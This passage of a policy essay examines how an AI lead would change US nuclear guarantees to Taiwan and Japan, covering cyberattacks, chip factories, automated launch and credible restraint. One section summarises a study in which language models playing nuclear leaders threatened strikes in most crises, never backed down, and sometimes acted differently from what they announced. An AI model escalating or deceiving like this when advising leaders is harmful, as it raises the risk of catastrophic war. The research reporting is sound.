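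An AI lead could also change which side had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If American drones defeated the invasion faster, Chinese leaders would sooner reach the point at which seven teams chose to use nuclear weapons. If China used AI to defeat the American fleet, the president would have to accept the loss of Taiwan or use nuclear weapons first. In the CSIS games, the United States and Japan typically lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships in the first week of fighting, and two American teams wrongly concluded that they were heading for defeat. Leaders facing an opponent with unfamiliar AI weapons could more easily make that mistake.

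Cyberattacks might help China win before the fleets met. The invasion game depended on Taiwan's decision to resist, and China could try to change that decision by shutting down phones, banks and power stations. It could also forge an order to surrender. In March 2022 a fake video showed Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian troops to lay down their arms, and he exposed it within hours by recording a reply. A Taiwanese president with no working network might take much longer to expose a fake. But nobody has shown that AI can keep a whole country's power off, and Taiwan could prepare by giving its army standing orders to ignore any announcement of surrender.

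In a blockade, AI could help China identify every ship bound for Taiwan and stop it with uncrewed boats, which would put fewer Chinese sailors in danger. If this made a quarantine almost bloodless, the United States would find it even harder to justify using force. An American lead in AI could help convoys avoid mines, and crewless cargo ships could make the crossing when commercial crews refused. The lead would not increase Taiwan's 10-day supply of natural gas. The island would need more storage tanks and tankers for that.

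### The chip factories

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the large majority of the world's most advanced chips, including those that Nvidia designs for AI. Its factories give Americans far more at stake in Taiwan than in the South China Sea, the case that Goldstein and Salib discuss. The more Taiwan is worth to the United States, the greater the nuclear risk a president would accept to defend it.

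Taiwan's chips give the United States a stronger reason to deter a war than to fight one, because American forces could win and the supply of new chips could still be cut off for years. The factories need constant electricity, imported chemicals and foreign machines, and Taiwan lost reliable power even in the war games it survived. AI companies could keep using the chips they already had, but they would struggle to get new ones.

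The factories could also give China a reason to attack. It would be unlikely to capture them in working order, but it might want to destroy them if its leaders feared that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI. A missile strike on TSMC would slow every American AI project at once. American export controls reduce what China would lose from such a strike, because they limit how much it benefits from Taiwan's most advanced chips. On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration added rules to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American AI computing power in overseas data centres, according to IBTimes UK. China would still lose many less advanced chips that its own industries need.

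TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona at the end of 2024 and in 2025 raised its planned investment there to $165 billion. Taiwan's government has tried to keep the newest production methods at home, partly because it thinks the factories help protect the island. If the Arizona factories eventually made enough chips for American AI companies, a US president would have less reason to risk a war over Taiwan. China would also have less reason to bomb the factories on Taiwan, but it would still claim the island, as it did long before TSMC existed.

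## What an AI lead would change in a nuclear guarantee

Japan is a better test than Taiwan of how a Chinese lead in AI would affect a patron's promise. Japan has a treaty with the United States and an explicit nuclear guarantee, whereas Taiwan has to guess whether the United States would fight for it.

The earlier formula, G/(G + L), gives the chance of nuclear retaliation needed to deter China, where G is China's expected gain and L is its loss from retaliation. An AI lead would mainly change G, which is China's chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus the cost of fighting. The numbers below are illustrative and keep L at 99.

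| | Without an AI lead | With an AI lead |
|---|---|---|
| China's chance of winning | 50% | 90% |
| Value of the prize | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of fighting | 4 | 1 |
| Expected gain (G) | 1 | 8 |
| Chance of retaliation needed to deter China | 1% | About 7.5% |

If Chinese leaders put the risk at five per cent, which was enough to deter Khrushchev over Berlin, the guarantee would hold in the first case but not in the second.

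The effect is limited, however. Even if China were certain to win at no cost, it would gain only 10, and a risk of just over nine per cent would deter it. The risk needed to deter it would rise much further only if China could also intercept most of the missiles fired at it. Cutting L from 99 to 9 would raise that risk to 47 per cent, but a defence that effective would come close to disarming the patron.

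The AI lead also changes which side should back down first. In the earlier example, the United States valued Japan's safety at 3 and would accept a nuclear risk of almost 3 per cent, much less than the 7.5 per cent China would accept with an AI lead. **To outlast China, the United States would have to value Japan's safety at more than 8.** If it valued Japan's safety at more than 10, it should outlast China however large China's lead became.

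The chance of retaliation would probably fall. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" depends on American forces joining a fight that could then get out of control. A president who expected to lose a fleet in a day might keep it in port, which would remove that risk.

### Speed

If China could take Okinawa in a day, it might finish before the American and Japanese governments had agreed on a response. The United States would then have to make China leave instead of stopping it from coming. Schwartz and Horowitz point out in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) that this is harder, partly because others can see a state give in to such a demand. Speed would therefore raise China's chance of winning and lower the chance of retaliation.

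A Chinese lead in AI could also make the United States more dangerous to attack. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) warns that fear of a rapid conventional defeat could lead states to automate nuclear launch. A less drastic step would be to give commanders their orders in advance. China might not know whether the United States had done so, and that uncertainty would help deter it.

### Finding out whether the patron is bluffing

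Suppose China thinks an American president is equally likely to be committed to Japan or not. If China attacked, a committed president would create a 20 per cent risk of nuclear war and an uncommitted one would create none. China therefore faces a 10 per cent risk, which is enough to deter it. If better intelligence let China find out which kind of president it faced, it would attack whenever the president was uncommitted, so Japan would be unprotected half the time.

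Accurate intelligence could also correct overconfidence. If China thought the president was only 25 per cent likely to be committed, the overall risk would be five per cent and China would attack. Accurate intelligence would stop China in the quarter of cases where the president was in fact committed.

*An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) describes how AI can combine data from hacked phones, cameras, drones and space sensors to track aircraft carriers, submarines and groups of leaders. Bracken compares this to car insurers' phone apps, which can show how a customer drives after an hour at a pub. A similar profile of American officials might reveal whether they were preparing for war. But surveillance cannot reveal when the American president would use nuclear weapons if he has not decided, and de Gaulle doubted that even the president knew.

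### Cyberattacks on the patron

China could also try to harm Americans at home if the United States defended Japan. In February 2024, American security agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, had broken into American energy, transport and water organisations and was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. If AI made such attacks more damaging, a president might decide against defending Okinawa to avoid months of blackouts in California.

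The attacks could easily have the opposite effect. De Gaulle expected the United States to use nuclear weapons only if it felt directly threatened, and an attack on California would make the war partly about American territory. China would do better to threaten blackouts than to cause them. Even then, it would have to guess whether the threat would frighten Americans or anger them.

### An ally that depends on the leader's AI

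If Japan's hospitals and ports depended on Chinese AI, China could threaten to cut off their access to it unless Japan grounded American aircraft. This could undermine the guarantee without any pressure on the United States. American forces needed Japanese bases to save Taiwan in the CSIS wargames, and they would need them at least as much to save Japan.

This kind of pressure makes American involvement less likely from the start, so unlike speed or cyberattacks, it adds no uncertainty that might frighten China. But it would work only if Japan first let the dependence develop, and Japan has strong reasons not to.

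### More troops, earlier nuclear use and shared AI

The United States could put more forces on Okinawa. If those forces cut China's chance of winning from 90 to 70 per cent and raised its losses from fighting from 1 to 3, China's expected gain would fall from 8 to 4. The risk needed to deter China would drop to just under four per cent.

The patron might struggle to afford this. Pimpale predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. At two American rocket companies he cites, research and development take up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, so a tenfold cut would also need large savings on production and parts. Pimpale thinks these are possible, because a navigation device that costs over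 $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. But even if AI only halved China's costs, the United States would find it expensive to keep up.

A cheaper option would be for the United States to threaten to use nuclear weapons as soon as Chinese troops landed. The threat would help only if China believed it, and the United States would have to accept the same 7.5 per cent risk of nuclear war that it was trying to impose on China. Japan might also object, because the first nuclear weapons could explode on its islands. West Germans had the same worry during the Cold War.

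The United States could also share its best AI with Japan. If American models were years behind China's, sharing them would do little to help win a battle, but it might still speed up decisions. Both governments could see the same evidence of an attack within minutes and agree in advance which attacks they would answer without further consultation. But Chinese hackers could then deceive both governments by compromising one shared system.

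### Automated retaliation

A patron's most extreme option would be to let a computer launch its nuclear weapons. China may doubt that a US president would sacrifice Los Angeles for Okinawa, but the prospect of losing a city would not stop a computer from launching unless someone had programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz think a state losing a conventional war may be especially tempted to automate launch, and a patron that lagged in AI could be in that position.

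One study tested how the British public and members of Parliament (MPs) respond to automated nuclear threats. In its scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops. In one version Russia's leaders keep control of the weapons, and in the other an AI system would launch them automatically. Each member of the public read one version, while MPs read both.

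| Participants | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO defied it | Attitude to defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | 20% strongly opposed with automation, 10.9% without |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | About 39% either way | Support 9 points lower with automation |

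Automation made the MPs less willing to defend Estonia but no more convinced that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and these answers look inconsistent. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the computer. Automation may also have given them a better excuse for backing down.

Making the threat explicit raised the MPs' estimates of the chance of nuclear use more than automating it did. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (2025), also included a vague Russian warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat and 39.1 per cent after the automated one.

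Britain is committed to defending Estonia, so these results show how an attacker could weaken a guarantee by using automation to frighten the patron out of defending its ally. Nobody has tested whether a patron could use automation to protect an ally. Schwartz and Horowitz think automation might also strengthen long-term deterrence, but their experiments covered only a crisis that had already begun.

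A patron would find automation harder to use than the Soviet Union did. The Soviet system, Dead Hand, checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and a loss of contact with the leadership, and even then an officer in a bunker decided whether to launch. A system guarding Japan would have to recognise a conventional invasion and tell it apart from a Chinese crew landing to rescue a sailor. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that hackers might be able to start a war through an automated system or disable it, and a state that led in AI would be the opponent most able to do either.

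The United States would also have to prove that the system existed. It could not safely show China the code, and China would know that the United States had a reason to bluff.

An automated system would also be dangerous in peacetime. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack. If an automated system had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of launching by mistake, the risk over 20 years would be 9.5 per cent. That is more than the 7.5 per cent risk that the United States needed China to fear, and it would exist even if China never planned an attack.

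Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects they found "meaningful but modest" and say that NATO countries should not automate nuclear launch. They recommend making retaliatory forces harder to destroy. Governments increasingly agree that humans must decide whether to launch, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that they have not agreed on what this means in practice.

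### AI advice in a nuclear crisis

A president could keep control of the weapons and still rely on AI for advice, especially with only minutes to decide. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. One country had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and some scenarios tested whether a country would stand by its allies. On each turn, the models announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

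AI models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of simulated crises, according to *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), a summary by King's College London. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model gave way or withdrew. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. When both sides' threats were believable, the conflict sped up.

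Deadlines changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but won 75 per cent of the games with one. Payne reports that one model seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to launch an all-out nuclear attack when it faced defeat at a deadline. If presidents listened to AI advisers that behaved like this, a Chinese attempt to seize Okinawa quickly would be more likely to cause a nuclear war. That would make the American guarantee more frightening to China, but also make a crisis harder to end.

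These results warrant caution. Each pair of models played only six games, and Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the study has not been peer reviewed. Every game produced a winner, whereas real crises often end in a compromise. Payne himself thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against known human behavior. He cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

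### Which patron has fallen behind

The formula gives different results for the three arrangements of leader and patron. If the United States led in AI and Russia lagged, Russia's promise to Belarus might be more believable than America's promise to Japan would be in the reverse case. Russia borders Belarus and would probably see an attack there as a threat to itself. Russia's arsenal could do as much damage as America's, so L would be just as large. Someone could therefore consistently trust Russia's promise and doubt America's, but only on the grounds that Russia has more at stake in Belarus than America has in Japan.

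France and Britain could threaten less damage. If L were 30 instead of 99, an AI lead that raised G from 1 to 8 would raise the required risk from about 3 per cent to 21 per cent. This would matter less if the attacker were Russia, because a European patron could be far behind China and the United States in AI without being behind Russia. The guarantee would be much weaker if China gave Russia its best military AI. If the United States were pressuring Europe, the main problem would be Europe's dependence on American cloud services, in addition to Britain's dependence on American missiles.

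### A slow lead and a fast one

A lead that grew over ten years would give the United States time to send more troops to Japan and develop better AI. Bracken expects technical advantages to be short-lived because rivals copy or counter them. But a lead that grew slowly could weaken the guarantee without any single event that would persuade American voters to pay for a response.

A lead that grew in a few months would leave little time to respond. Pimpale suggests that a lagging state could disrupt the leader's supply chains, corrupt its training data or sabotage its training runs. He thinks these measures would work only if the state acted before the leader had trained sufficiently capable systems. He also doubts that the leader would sign a treaty to limit its advantage, because only the lagging state would benefit.

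An AI lead gained quickly would encourage the United States to act before it knew how serious the danger was. Japan might then fear both that the United States would start a war with China and that it would stay out of one.

### Can an AI leader promise restraint?

The leader could try to calm these fears by promising not to abuse its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might do this if it led in AI, so that a rival would not start a war out of fear that American AI would soon threaten its survival.

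Their model shows why ordinary promises might fail. Suppose dominating a rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader. If it would lose 20 in reputation by breaking its promise, it would still gain 80. The promise is believable only if the leader would lose at least 100 by breaking it. Giving up 120 in advance to show good intentions doesn't help, because that loss is the same whether or not the leader keeps its promise, and domination would still be worth another 100. An aggressive leader would willingly make that sacrifice to avoid a war while it was still vulnerable.

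Patell and Guest describe two further difficulties. Advanced AI could make the leading state so powerful that penalties which look severe today would no longer matter. That state's intentions could also change, because new people took office or because power changed the people already there.

The United States could start with modest measures. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, but it would need to word the law carefully. A bill proposed in 2014 covered only combat involving members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week or that the president expected to last that long, so a similar law might not cover an AI-enabled attack, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

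Patell and Guest also suggest three more speculative measures:

- The leader could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the leader broke its promise.
- It could build weapons that work only after an enemy attacks, or only outside certain areas.
- It could install a system that shuts down some of its own military data centres if it launches a first strike.

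A rival would have good reasons to doubt all of these. It would have to check that the leader had no secret data centres or unrestricted weapons. The leader might trick a defensive weapon into detecting an attack, take its chips back by force, or use a restricted AI to build an unrestricted one. Patell and Guest accept that a rival certain of American hostility would be very hard to reassure. They are more hopeful about rivals that are unsure whether the United States could gain such power or would use it, because a small increase in confidence might be enough to prevent a war.

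Indonesia would get less from these promises than a nuclear-armed rival. The leader's main reason to reassure Russia or China is to avoid a dangerous war, and Indonesia cannot threaten one. A promise not to threaten a country's survival would also allow the leader to demand a naval base. Indonesia would benefit more if the leader's AI refused to help violate any country's sovereignty, but Indonesia would be even less able than Russia or China to check that the AI would refuse.

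If China led in AI, a Chinese promise never to threaten American survival might even worry Japan. If Americans believed the promise, they would have less reason to fear what China might do after conquering Japan, and so less reason to risk nuclear war to prevent the conquest. To reassure Japan as well, China would have to promise separately to leave Japan alone, and Japan would have to believe it.
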